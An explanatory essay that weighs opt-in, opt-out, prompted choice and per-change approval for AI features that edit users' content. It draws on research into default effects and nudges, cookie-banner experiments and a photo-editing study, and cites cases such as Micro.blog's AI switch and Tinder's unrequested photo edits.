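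Some additions help readers but go against someone else's interests. Facebook's early photo descriptions could name people only if they had explicitly opted in, and the company stopped including names in 2021. YouTube adds location tags to some Shorts, its short videos, to help viewers search for places. A tag might also show strangers where a creator spends time, though creators can change the tags or opt out, according to YouTube's *Creator updates*. Labels on AI-made videos can help viewers against the author's wishes, and YouTube does not let creators remove them when it is highly confident that AI was involved.

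The fact that an author hasn't agreed to an AI addition is a weak reason to leave it out when other people need it, it is usually accurate, they can tell that software made it, and the author can correct or remove it. Captions and image descriptions come closest to meeting these conditions, though a company could sometimes let readers decide whether to generate them. Apps such as Be My Eyes and Seeing AI describe images when a blind person asks, without attaching anything to the author's post. Readers who don't have such an app still depend on what the service provides.

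### The companies' own interest

Companies also turn AI features on because they benefit from wider use. High usage figures help managers show that spending on AI is paying off, and a feature that is on by default will nearly always have more users than one that is off. Dubbing can also bring in advertising money. PPC Land explained that views from markets with cheaper advertising lower the average earned per view but increase total revenue. YouTube tells creators that automatic dubs are "all gain and no pain", although it warns on its help page of mistakes with names, idioms and accents.

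None of this makes the six arguments wrong. An accurate description helps a blind person just as much whether Facebook wrote it out of kindness or to keep people on the site. Supporters of asking first may also have money at stake, as did the actors' union and the talent agency that objected to Meta's image tool.

The commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, especially for the claim that most informed users would choose the feature, because a team whose success depends on usage will be tempted to assume this. It also helps to check whether a company reasons the same way about features that earn it nothing. Meta didn't when it ended Instagram's opt-in encryption for lack of use.

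## The case for making users decide, or approve each change

Under both opt-in and opt-out, a company has to guess what a silent user wants. Supporters of a third view say the company can ask, as Microsoft has promised to do before its AI adds a credit to a user's work. The company can use a prompted choice, which legal scholars call active choosing, or ask users to approve each change. Most of the evidence on active choosing comes from pensions and health insurance, where employers have required people to answer.

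### What people choose when they have to answer

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied US workplace pensions. When new employees had to say whether they wanted to join, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under the usual opt-in procedure. Within three months, their savings had reached a pattern that would have taken thirty months under opt-in. Many people who don't sign up for a pension are evidently just putting it off.

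A second example is home delivery of prescriptions, which cost patients less than collecting them from a pharmacy. Only 6% took it up when they had to opt in. *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults, and the Incentive to Choose* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2021) examined a programme that made employees choose between home delivery and the pharmacy to keep their insurance subsidy. Home delivery was chosen by 42% and the pharmacy by 39%, while 19% never answered. A manager who saw only the 6% would have concluded that hardly anyone wanted home delivery, but switching everyone to it would have gone against the wishes of the 39%. Employees who stood to save most from home delivery were more likely to choose it, so employees were probably not picking at random.

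The 19% still needed a default, even though they were asked to choose. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, accepts that there must always be a rule for people who decline to choose. In the prescription programme, employees who didn't answer lost their subsidy, and Beshears and colleagues think this threat was key to getting the others to answer. A photo app has no comparable threat unless it locks Marta out of her albums until she presses a button. If she keeps closing the app without answering, the prompt has the same effect as opt-in.

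### Users who would rather not choose

Sunstein's main point is that active choosing can be paternalistic. Some people prefer not to choose, because they are busy, find the question confusing or don't want to be responsible for a bad result. A company that makes them choose anyway, because it thinks choosing is good for them, is overriding what they want. One of his examples is a social network that won't admit new users until they have picked their privacy settings.

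Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* describes the mental effort of answering as a tax and as "an intrusion on autonomy" in its own right. Its examples are voter registration and school meals, where few people would object to automatic enrolment. Organ donation is a harder decision. *Nudging to donate organs* argues that making everyone choose is the best way to give people what they themselves would judge right, but concedes that forcing someone to make a difficult decision is coercive.

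Deciding whether to sharpen holiday photos is much easier than deciding what should happen to one's organs. But Marta uses dozens of apps, and any of them may add several AI features a year, so the number of such decisions is a problem.

Sunstein's compromise is "simplified active choosing", which lets people either choose or rely on the default. Marta's screen would have a third button, perhaps labelled "use the recommended setting". But the people he describes in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) hand their decisions to an institution they trust, and a company that wants high usage figures for its AI has a reason to recommend "on". If it does, and most people press the third button just to clear the screen, the result is the same as opt-out.

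He concludes that whether to ask people or set a default depends largely on how burdensome it is to decide and how much harm a wrong decision does. By 2017 he had published *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, making people choose works best when they tend to procrastinate and want very different things from one another, while automatic enrolment works better when they know little about finance.

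AI edits often meet both conditions for asking, because people put off looking through settings and their tastes in retouching vary a lot. Lack of knowledge is less of a problem than with pensions, provided the app shows people the result. Marta can tell whether an edited photo still looks like her mother, even though she may know nothing about image models. A seller reviewing a new title is in a weaker position, because she can check whether it describes the camera correctly but not whether it will attract more buyers.

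### When a question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how software could decide whether to ask. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research project that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking and left it for the user to check. If the user ignored the question, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

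The same reasoning applies to photos. Let *p* be the probability that Marta wants a picture sharpened, *B* the benefit to her of a sharpening she wants, and *H* the harm of one she doesn't. Sharpening without asking is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). If an unwanted edit is three times as bad as a missed one, the app should sharpen without asking only when *p* is above 75%.

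Asking also bothers the user, by an amount *C*, but it prevents both kinds of mistake if she answers correctly. It is the best option when *C* is smaller than both *pB* and (1 − *p*)*H*. With *B* at 1, *H* at 3 and *C* at 0.1, the app should ask whenever *p* is between 10% and about 97%. So a question that bothers her this little is worth asking in nearly every case where there is real doubt. The range narrows quickly as questions become more annoying, and when *C* is 0.75 or more, asking is never best.

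Timing affects *C*. Horvitz wanted software to take account of what the user was paying attention to, and to wait if an interruption would be less distracting later. A good time to ask Marta might be when she opens a blurred picture to share it. A screen about AI settings would get in her way if she were at a bus stop trying to show a friend a photo.

### One question, or different defaults for old and new users

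A one-time prompt is the easiest way to ask for consent, but people answer it before they know what the feature will do to the rest of their work. Their single yes may cover edits that look nothing like the example on the screen.

The blogging service Micro.blog avoided prompting users by setting different defaults for existing and new users. In *New AI global setting*, its founder, Reece (2024), announced one switch for all AI in an account. It was off for existing users unless they had already used an AI feature, such as automatic podcast transcripts, and on for anyone who joined from that day. In January 2026, in *AI strategy for 2026*, Reece called it a "global opt-out checkbox" and wrote that all background tasks check it before they use a language model. He listed it again in February in *Defining consent for AI* (2026). Neither post restates the defaults, though "opt-out" fits an account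 that starts with AI on.

The split respects people who filled their blogs before the AI arrived, but those who never read the announcement miss a feature they would have liked. New users get plain opt-out, so the service becomes mostly opt-out as they outnumber the old ones. A single switch also extends consent to features that don't exist yet. Micro.blog's *Photos search with AI* describes a later addition that writes descriptions and keywords for paying subscribers' photos if the switch is on. A podcaster who had the switch on for transcripts would have started getting photo descriptions as well.

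That matters less than it might, because at launch users had to copy and paste the descriptions into their blog posts. Readers saw only what the blogger had pasted in. Perhaps by accident, Micro.blog had combined an account-wide default with approval of each change.

### What photo editors thought of AI proposals

In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) tested something close to approval of each change. They built a photo editor called Atelier, in which a user types a request such as "make the leaves pop" and the AI proposes up to six adjustments, each with a starting value. The user sees the effect on the picture and can move the sliders, accept the proposal, or dismiss it to restore the earlier values.

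Twelve people took part, half of them professionals and half at an intermediate level by their own assessment. Each edited one photo with the AI proposals and another without them, for about 20 minutes each, and the researchers varied the order. The plain version kept some AI tools, such as one for selecting objects. Afterwards the participants compared the two:

| Question | Favoured AI proposals | No difference | Favoured plain version |
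|---|---|---|---|
| Which version did you prefer overall? | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| In which did you feel more in control? | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| In which was the picture more your own work? | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Participants also rated their control lower with the AI on a separate scale. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers ran many such tests, so it could be due to chance.

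In interviews, participants saw authorship as directing the AI and refining what it produced. One asked for a grass background, got a Swedish lake, and kept it. The picture was "a co-op", this participant said, but the decision to keep the lake was not the AI's. Another distinguished changes to what the picture shows from help with exposure or contrast, which they didn't consider meaningful co-creation.

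Participants felt in control because they could adjust, undo or refuse a proposal. That control was limited, because the AI still decided which proposals they saw. One participant got "a little hooked" on the suggestions and admitted to thinking less. Another wanted to be able to turn the AI off completely, so users may still need an off switch even with a good preview.

Even people who liked the AI turned down much of what it offered, accepting 2.00 proposals and dismissing 2.58 on average. This is a good argument for having users approve each change, since their agreement to use the feature would have been a poor guide to what they thought of each edit. But working this way did not save effort. Participants took about 16 and a half minutes with either version, and they made more than twice as many manual adjustments per minute when they had the AI's proposals.

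The study is small, and the researchers supplied the photos, which probably weakened any feeling of ownership. Participants had also asked for most of the proposals they received. The results are encouraging for people who want help editing a picture, but they are much weaker evidence about how Marta would react to thirty proposals she never requested. The study also did not test how people react when an app alters a picture they have already published.

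### An invented example with 1,000 users

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 700 want a new editing feature and 300 don't, and that one in ten users who dislike the default setting will change it.

| Design | Users whose work changes against their wishes | Users who go without something they wanted | Users interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Off by default | 0 | 630 | 0 |
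| Prompt that everyone answers correctly | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

More than twice as many people are dissatisfied when the feature is off, but the two complaints are not equally serious. Opt-out does more harm than opt-in if one unwanted change is more than about 2.3 times as bad as one missed benefit (630 divided by 270). An unwanted change probably isn't that bad if it mildly sharpens a photo in a private album, but it easily could be if it smooths a face on a public profile.

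A prompt removes complaints about both missed benefits and unwanted changes, but it interrupts everyone. It does less harm than opt-in if each interruption is less than 63% as bad for a user as a missed benefit. To do less harm than opt-out as well, each interruption must be less than 27% as bad as an unwanted change. Five seconds is a short time to spend on a decision about years of photos, but if a feature only removes the odd speck of dust, the interruption may outweigh the benefit.

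Not everyone will answer the prompt. If 19% don't, as in the prescription programme, and the app leaves their photos unchanged, about 133 people who wanted the feature will still go without it. The prompt remains better than opt-in as long as interrupting someone is less than about half as bad as leaving them without a feature they wanted.

Approving each change is far more work for users. If all 1,000 users have thirty photos to review, they face 30,000 decisions. The total burden would match the harm of opt-in if each decision were about a fiftieth as bad as a missed benefit. Showing all thirty photos on one screen, where the user can remove the bad ones before accepting the rest, would reduce that burden. The main advantage of approval is that users can accept only the edits they want. The table leaves this out because it includes only people who want all of a feature's edits or none of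 them.

The figure of 2.3 assumes that the switch is equally easy to find under opt-in and opt-out. If the company advertises the off switch so well that half of the 300 use it, only 150 people have their work changed against their wishes, and an unwanted change must be worse than 4.2 missed benefits before opt-out does more harm. Making the feature equally easy to turn on under opt-in would bring the figure back to 2.3. The case for opt-out therefore improves only if its switch is easier to find than the one under opt-in, and companies have little commercial reason to make it easier.

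### Where the three views disagree

Much of the argument depends on how strongly defaults influence users' choices. If nine in ten dissatisfied users changed the setting instead of one in ten, opt-out would leave 30 people with unwanted changes and opt-in would leave 70 without the feature. It would then be hard to justify interrupting all 1,000 users to make them choose, and the default would matter much less to either side than it does now.

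The three camps also interpret inaction differently. Supporters of asking first think a user who does nothing has given no permission. Supporters of opt-out think silence is acceptable if most informed users would have said yes, and Amazon treats silence as approval. People who favour prompts want users to answer because they think silence reveals very little either way.

People who agreed on both points could still disagree about how much harm an unwanted change does and whether anyone can undo it. Someone thinking of a sharpened beach photo, with the original one tap away, will put the harm well below 2.3 missed benefits, while someone thinking of a wrong title on the listing for a camera that has already sold will put it much higher. Both may be right about their own example, so one rule is unlikely to suit every AI feature.

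Features also differ in whether anyone besides the author has a stake in the result. Prompts and previews let the author decide, which seems right for a retouched portrait. But if the feature describes photos for blind readers, each author who declines or never answers also decides for those readers, who had no say. The table of 1,000 users leaves them out, and including them would strengthen the case for leaving descriptions on.

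## How strongly defaults move choices

In the hypothetical example of 1,000 users, nine in ten people who disliked a default never changed it. As a result, 970 users ended up with the feature when it was on by default, and 70 when it was off. The default effect is the difference between those shares, 97% and 7%, or 90 percentage points. It equals the share of dissatisfied users who keep the default, as long as that share is the same whether the feature starts on or off. If only 30% kept it, the default effect would be 30 points.

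Experiments on defaults can test the assumption. The average effect they found is much smaller than 90 points. A few found no effect, and in two cases making an option the default made people less likely to choose it.

### Organ donors and pension savers

In the best-known experiment, Johnson and Goldstein (*Do Defaults Save Lives?*, 2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors, using one of three versions of the question. In the opt-in version, participants imagined that they had just moved to a state where nobody was a donor without signing up. In the opt-out version, everyone was a donor unless they refused. The neutral version had no default. Under opt-in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

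If participants' choices in the neutral version reflect what they wanted, opt-in failed to register almost half of the willing donors, while opt-out registered very few people who would have said no. But the experiment was small, with 161 participants according to *In the Literature* (2005), a review in a medical ethics journal. With about 54 people in each group, the true gap between opt-in and opt-out could plausibly have been from 23 to 57 percentage points.

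Many participants may also have had no settled preference before they read the question. According to *In the Literature*, Johnson and Goldstein argued that people often construct their preferences when asked, depending on how the question is put. This is a difficulty for supporters of prompted choice, who hope a neutral question will reveal what users already want.

Defaults also matter when real money is involved. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2001 workplace pension study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. Employees were 50% more likely to take part when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out than when they had to sign up. An increase of that size would raise participation from, say, 50 employees in every 100 to 75.

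In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Johnson, repeated the organ question word for word with 600 people in the US. They assigned participants at random to opt-in or opt-out. Under opt-out 61% agreed, compared with 59% across both groups, so the opt-in figure was probably about 57%. The difference was not statistically significant. A sample of 600 would almost certainly have revealed a gap of 40 points, so either the effect had shrunk or the 2003 experiment had overstated it. Perhaps more people had made up their minds about donation by 2025, but the team did not test this.

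The same 600 people also chose between a cheap electricity supplier and a green one, and here the default had a large effect. Making the green supplier the default multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.7, which would raise a 40% share to about 64%.

Peng and colleagues were testing "digital twins", AI models meant to answer as particular people would. Unlike the human participants, the twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, with 88% agreeing under opt-out, and no significant effect for electricity. The researchers suspect that the famous organ experiment was in the models' training data. A company that tested a new default on simulated users could be badly wrong about what real users would do.

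### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three ways defaults can influence choices, which can work together: switching takes effort, people may see the default as a recommendation, and they tend to treat it as something they already have. Each leads to a different prediction about an AI setting.

If people keep defaults because changing them takes effort, a default's effect should depend on how easy the switch is to reach. Marta would be quite likely to turn sharpening off if the button were next to the sharpened photo, and much less likely if it were four menus deep. Chile made opting out of organ donation much harder. People could once opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

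If people read a default as advice, its effect should depend on whether they trust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted the designers' intentions. More users should therefore keep the default AI setting when they trust the app's maker than when they suspect it of trying to raise usage figures. The default could even backfire if users turn a feature off because the company turned it on.

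The third mechanism, which psychologists call endowment, is that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite another experiment in which a policy became more attractive when researchers arbitrarily labelled it the status quo. With AI edits, endowment can work for or against the default. Marta already has 400 photos in her album as she took them, so replacing them with sharpened versions may feel like a loss even though the setting was on by default. Someone who joined last week and has only seen sharpened uploads may feel that turning the feature off takes something away. Micro.blog's decision to leave AI off for existing users and on for new ones fits this pattern.

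Inattention alone can keep people with a default, and it was the main explanation in the Sacramento electricity trial. A user who has never heard of a setting may leave it unchanged even if it is easy to change, they don't trust the company, and they feel no attachment to the result.

Telling people about a default may not weaken it much once they are looking at it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, concludes that disclosing a nudge (a design change that steers people without removing options) leaves them about as susceptible to it. Whether they already wanted the option does affect how susceptible they are. A notice saying "we have turned on sharpening" might therefore change few minds among people with no opinion about sharpening. It would be more useful to a photographer who hates sharpening, because she could act on that view.

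### What an effect size of 0.68 means

To combine studies of pensions, organ donation and electricity, researchers have to put the results on one scale. They usually use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For example, if employees' monthly savings have a standard deviation of $100 and automatic enrolment raises the average by $68, *d* is 0.68. If savings follow a bell curve, an average person in the automatic group then saves more than about 75% of the people who had to sign up. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

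For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages into *d* with this formula, where *p*₁ is the share choosing the option under opt-out and *p*₂ is the share under opt-in:

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The same *d* can correspond to different percentage-point gaps. A *d* of 0.68 raises a feature's share of users from 50% to about 81%, or from 5% to about 29%. The rise from 42% to 82% in the 2003 organ experiment is a *d* of about 0.85.

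Jachimowicz and colleagues collected every comparison of opt-in with opt-out they could find up to May 2017. They found 58 comparisons in 35 articles, covering 73,675 people and including the Sacramento trial. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points.

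With a 27-point effect, 27% of the dissatisfied users in the example of 1,000 would keep the default, instead of 90%. Opt-out would leave 81 people with changes they didn't want, and opt-in would leave 189 without a feature they wanted. The threshold for choosing between opt-in and opt-out would still be 2.3. But a prompt would do less harm than opt-in only if each interruption were less than 19% as bad as a missed benefit, down from 63%.

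The average is a poor guide to any single case, though. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found none, and two found that the default significantly reduced the share of people choosing the preselected option. Chance explained only about 2% of the variation in results, and differences between the studies explained the rest.

Defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying a product or service. Their effects seemed smaller on environmental decisions, but that result was only borderline significant in the first analysis. Jachimowicz and colleagues guess that people have weaker preferences about purchases than about the environment. By that logic, a default should strongly affect someone who has never thought about photo sharpening but have little effect on a wedding photographer. Peng and colleagues later found a large effect for green electricity,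 though, so the categories don't predict individual cases well.

To test the three mechanisms, two trained assistants read a description of each study and rated how strongly its design engaged each one. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, though the status quo result was weaker under a different statistical method. Effort made no detectable difference.

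Despite this result, companies that bury a switch may still affect people's choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that few of the experiments varied how hard it was to change the default, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect. Their ratings were also rough, since hardly any of the original researchers had measured what participants thought. Even after accounting for the mechanisms and every study characteristic they recorded, most of the variation remained unexplained.

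### Whether publication bias explains the results

Studies that find an effect are more likely to reach a journal than studies that find nothing, so an average of published results can be too high. This problem, called publication bias, is central to a dispute about nudges, which include reminders and labels as well as defaults.

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults were at the top of the range, at 0.62. They saw signs of publication bias and calculated that severe bias would reduce the overall average almost to zero, but they thought the data only partly supported assuming bias that severe.

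Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of publication bias, and the overall effect fell to 0.04. They gave no separate result for defaults, which belong to a group of nudges that change how options are arranged. The estimate for that group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.43, and the evidence for and against an average effect was almost evenly balanced. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

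Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they made an exception for defaults. This concession is notable coming from critics, although one of them, Goldstein, ran the 2003 organ experiment with Johnson. They also support the exception by citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

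A smaller analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, put the effect of defaults at 0.58 on the basis of 14 results. The estimates compare as follows:

| Analysis | Average *d* for all nudges | *d* for defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 (corrected version) | 0.62 (first version) |
| *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | Not compared here | 0.58 |
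| Maier and colleagues, adjusted for publication bias | 0.04 | 0.12 for the group that includes defaults |
| Szaszi and colleagues, adjusted for publication bias | −0.01 to 0.08 | No figure, but named as an exception |

The three estimates for defaults alone are similar, but they probably draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the adjusted averages. The models behind them assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Because 91% of the results in the data are positive, a near-zero average also implies that researchers left most of those failures unpublished. If most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, the same data could arise with much less publication bias.

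In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) object to averaging such different studies at all. The data include an experiment in which diners ate more pasta because the cafeteria served bigger portions, and another in which people ordered fewer vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them separately. A restaurant could learn nothing from an average of the two. They also suggest that publication bias can make the effect of defaults look too small, because researchers may not bother to study an effect that everybody already knows about. A check by Jachimowicz and colleagues suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and adding eight hypothetical ones raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution, since such checks are unreliable when studies differ so much.

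The true average for defaults may well be lower than 0.68, and neither reply to Mertens and colleagues gives a corrected figure. But selective publication can't easily explain a result like the gap of about 70 points in the Sacramento trial. Some defaults clearly have very large effects, though it's hard to predict which ones.

### From recorded consent to donated organs

Researchers usually measure whether people end up with the default option, which may be very different from the outcome people care about. Johnson and Goldstein compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries. The rates ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands among opt-in countries, and from 85.9% to 99.98% among opt-out countries. But the opt-out figures count everyone who never objected, including people who never thought about it, and recorded consent does not always lead to a transplant.

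Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, looked at actual donations around the time countries switched to opt-out and concluded that the switch did not increase donation rates. Dallacker said in the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* that a switch is unlikely to raise donations without other measures, such as investment in health care and public awareness campaigns. The statement also stresses the role of relatives.

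*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* made a larger comparison, between six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and 18 that kept opt-in. All six at first let families override the presumed consent. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that organ donations from deceased donors rose after the switch, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The evidence on opt-out organ donation is mixed. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2020), a systematic review, calls presumed consent a promising way to increase donations, provided that hospitals are well organised and families get support. According to *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England Tell Us …?*, eight of the ten countries with the most deceased donations in 2022 had opt-out systems. But governments usually make other changes when they introduce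 opt-out laws, and the evaluation cites recent evidence that the law alone makes little or no lasting difference.

Pension enrolment has a similar weakness as a measure. An automatically enrolled employee who cashes in the account when changing jobs counts as a success in the enrolment figures but may have saved very little for retirement.

Defaults affect AI edits more directly than they affect organ donation, because no relative or surgeon has to agree before an app sharpens Marta's photos. If the setting is on, the app changes them. But Marta may not like the results. A company learns little about her satisfaction by counting sharpened photos, just as a government learns little about transplants by counting people who never objected to organ donation.

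### Consent screens

Cookie banners are the closest experimental parallel to a screen about an AI setting, because people see them while trying to do something else. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) cite a 2019 study by Utz and colleagues as evidence that manipulative designs may influence what people accept. Graßl and colleagues give less weight to a 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues because that study's participants were not representative of the public.

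Graßl and colleagues ran two experiments with people in the UK. In the first, 228 participants believed they were giving their first impressions of eight news websites. Each site opened with a banner asking for permission to track them, and they could see the site whichever answer they gave. The banners covered every combination of three design features. On half of them "Agree" was already selected, on half "Agree" was in a more prominent colour, and on half "Do Not Agree" appeared only after a click on "Manage options".

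Participants agreed 93.8% of the time, and only 4% gave different answers on different sites. None of the three designs had a clear effect. Because nearly everyone already agreed, preselecting "Agree" could not have raised the rate much, so this result doesn't show that defaults are weak.

One of the eight banners used none of the designs, so it was a prompted choice. Since so few people varied their answers, nearly everyone must have agreed there too, though the text mentioned no benefit from tracking. Participants said they had not read the banner at all in 40% of cases and had read all of it in only 10%. Graßl and colleagues suspect that people agreed out of habit, because many real websites don't let them in until they accept. A prompt about AI edits that looks like a cookie banner could get the same automatic "yes". The earlier example, in which everyone answers the prompt correctly,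 is therefore a best case.

The second experiment, with 255 new participants, reversed the designs to favour refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and more than a third of participants now varied their answers. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about 2.5. Colour again made no clear difference. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so the fall from 93.8% is less certain than the effects within the second experiment.

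Refusing wasn't necessarily a more thoughtful decision than agreeing. When asked what they had chosen, participants in Graßl and colleagues' second experiment were wrong about 15.3% of their decisions, compared with 2.6% in the first. Many had probably pressed a button out of habit and assumed that they had agreed as usual. A default that protects users can work without their noticing, which helps if the aim is protection but makes it harder to interpret the result as a choice.

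The researchers also asked participants how much control each banner gave them over their data. Participants reported little control, averaging 32 out of 100 in the first experiment and 40 in the second. The researchers had expected people to feel less in control when an option was harder to reach, but in both experiments people felt slightly more. One possible reason is that a button called "Manage options" suggests control, even when its purpose is to put people off. If so, a company could improve its survey scores by adding a settings page that makes refusal slower. Surveys about control therefore can't replace checking how many people manage to do what they want.

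Graßl and colleagues think the scores may be low partly because participants answered with a slider set to "Not at all" by default.

### Applying the results to users' own work

Most of these experiments showed participants the choice directly. App users often don't see it, and a default should have a larger effect when nobody sees the setting than when everyone must answer a question. The Sacramento trial is closer to an AI setting because the utility's customers could ignore its letters for months. For an unannounced AI feature, an effect of 70 points is therefore more believable than the average of 27, and the assumption that nine in ten dissatisfied users keep the default is high but not absurd.

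Defaults may affect choices less than they do in surveys once people notice a change to something they made. Participants in the organ donation and electricity experiments answered hypothetical questions about matters they may have rarely considered. Marta knows what her mother looks like, and the endowment effect inclines her to prefer her original to the edited version. She can also notice the change each time she uploads, whereas someone enrolled in a pension scheme by default may not look at it again for years.

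Some AI changes are easier to notice than others. A smoothed face is hard to miss in one's own portrait, but people are less likely to notice a description that only screen readers read aloud, or a co-author line in a code history they seldom open. People will probably keep the default more often for these less visible additions, even if they would object to them if they knew.

Trust could strengthen or weaken a default's effect. Someone who has used a photo app happily for ten years may take its default AI setting as good advice. But the distrust of AI companies in the Pew figures Enzor-DeMeo cites would weaken the effect for many others.

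Neither these experiments nor the photo-editing study by Amin and colleagues altered anything that participants had made, so they don't show how large the effect would be for AI edits.

A company could test the default's effect directly and fairly simply. It could randomly assign consenting users to start with sharpening on, start with it off, or choose through a neutral prompt, then compare how many in each group had it on after a month. To find out whether those users had really chosen it, the company would then need to show everyone their own photos before and after sharpening and ask which they wanted to keep.

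## Whether keeping an AI setting on means agreeing to it

Companies rarely publish experiments like that. When users complain about an AI feature, a company is more likely to cite the feature's keep rate, the share of users who left a change or setting in place after the company applied it. Tinder did this in July 2026 to defend a tool that had edited people's dating profiles, saying that over 90% of those who received an edited photo kept it. Mozilla has an even higher figure for Firefox, where about 1% of users turned AI off completely, but its chief executive doesn't think this shows that people like AI.

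### Tinder's edited profile photos

Tinder announced its Photo Enhance tool in March 2026 along with other AI features. Gizmodo reported that tests would begin a few weeks later in parts of the US. According to Tinder's help page, the tool sharpens blurry pictures, adjusts brightness and exposure, and improves clarity. Tinder did not design it to change facial features or skin tone, and said an automatic check confirmed that each edited photo still looked like its owner.

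Tinder's tool looked for photos that showed a face and had a technical fault, edited them, and put the new versions on users' profiles. The app notified users only once an edit was live, according to Creative Bloq's *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images*. Tinder had not asked users whether they wanted the tool, and they seemed to have no way to opt out beforehand.

Users who knew about an edit could reverse it fairly easily. The notification led to a slider for comparing the two versions and an option to disable the edit. Users who ignored the notification could still get the original back by opening the profile editor and tapping an "Enhance" button on the photo, because Tinder had kept both files.

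Tinder's photo enhancement was opt-out. A user who did nothing had an edited photo on their profile, and people had to refuse the edits one photo at a time. Tinder's help page makes this sound more like approval of each change, because it calls the edits "suggestions" and mentions users who "save" an enhanced photo.

Jeni Rubin, who posted a TikTok video about the tool, logged in after a month away and found that Tinder had edited her photo. "Those are not my teeth," she said in an interview quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*. She also found it off-putting that Tinder hadn't asked her to opt in first. Other users said the tool had added teeth to closed-mouth smiles, lightened their skin, removed freckles or altered hairlines. Some compared the results to catfishing, and some reportedly deleted their profiles. These individual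 reports don't show how often the edits went wrong, but they describe changes that Tinder said the tool was not designed to make.

A writer for Star Observer, an Australian LGBTQ newspaper, had a similar experience before the pause. In *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*, he describes finding a picture of himself with waxy skin and a swollen eyelid. He had no memory of using AI, and worked out what had happened only when he saw a button marked "Enhanced" below the photo. He also recalls that when Tinder announced its new features, critics focused on an opt-in feature that scans the pictures on a user's phone. The automatic edits attracted much less attention.

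Tinder paused its AI photo enhancement tool in 13 US states at the end of July. PULSE's *Tinder pauses AI tool after it gave some daters unsolicited makeovers* (2026), a page that tracks news coverage, lists reports from NBC News and four other outlets, one with "extremely violating" in its headline. Tinder said the tool had affected only a small number of users. According to press accounts, it defended the tool by citing internal tests in which more than 90% of users who received an enhanced image kept it and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate.

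Tinder's keep rate would probably have been much lower if the tool had given most people strange teeth and most of them had noticed. But the figures don't show how many users knew about the edit or how many liked it.

### How different reactions produce the same keep rate

A user reverses an edit only if they notice it, object to it and then do something about it. The share of users who reverse it is therefore:

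share who reverse = share who notice × share of those who object × share of objectors who act

Everyone else counts as having kept the edit. The table below gives three invented examples with the same keep rate. The last column assumes that people who haven't noticed the edit would object to it as often as people who have.

| Notice the edit | Object, among those who notice | Act, among those who object | Reverse the edit | Keep the edit | Keepers who object or would object, per 100 users |
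|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 30 |
| 25% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 70 |

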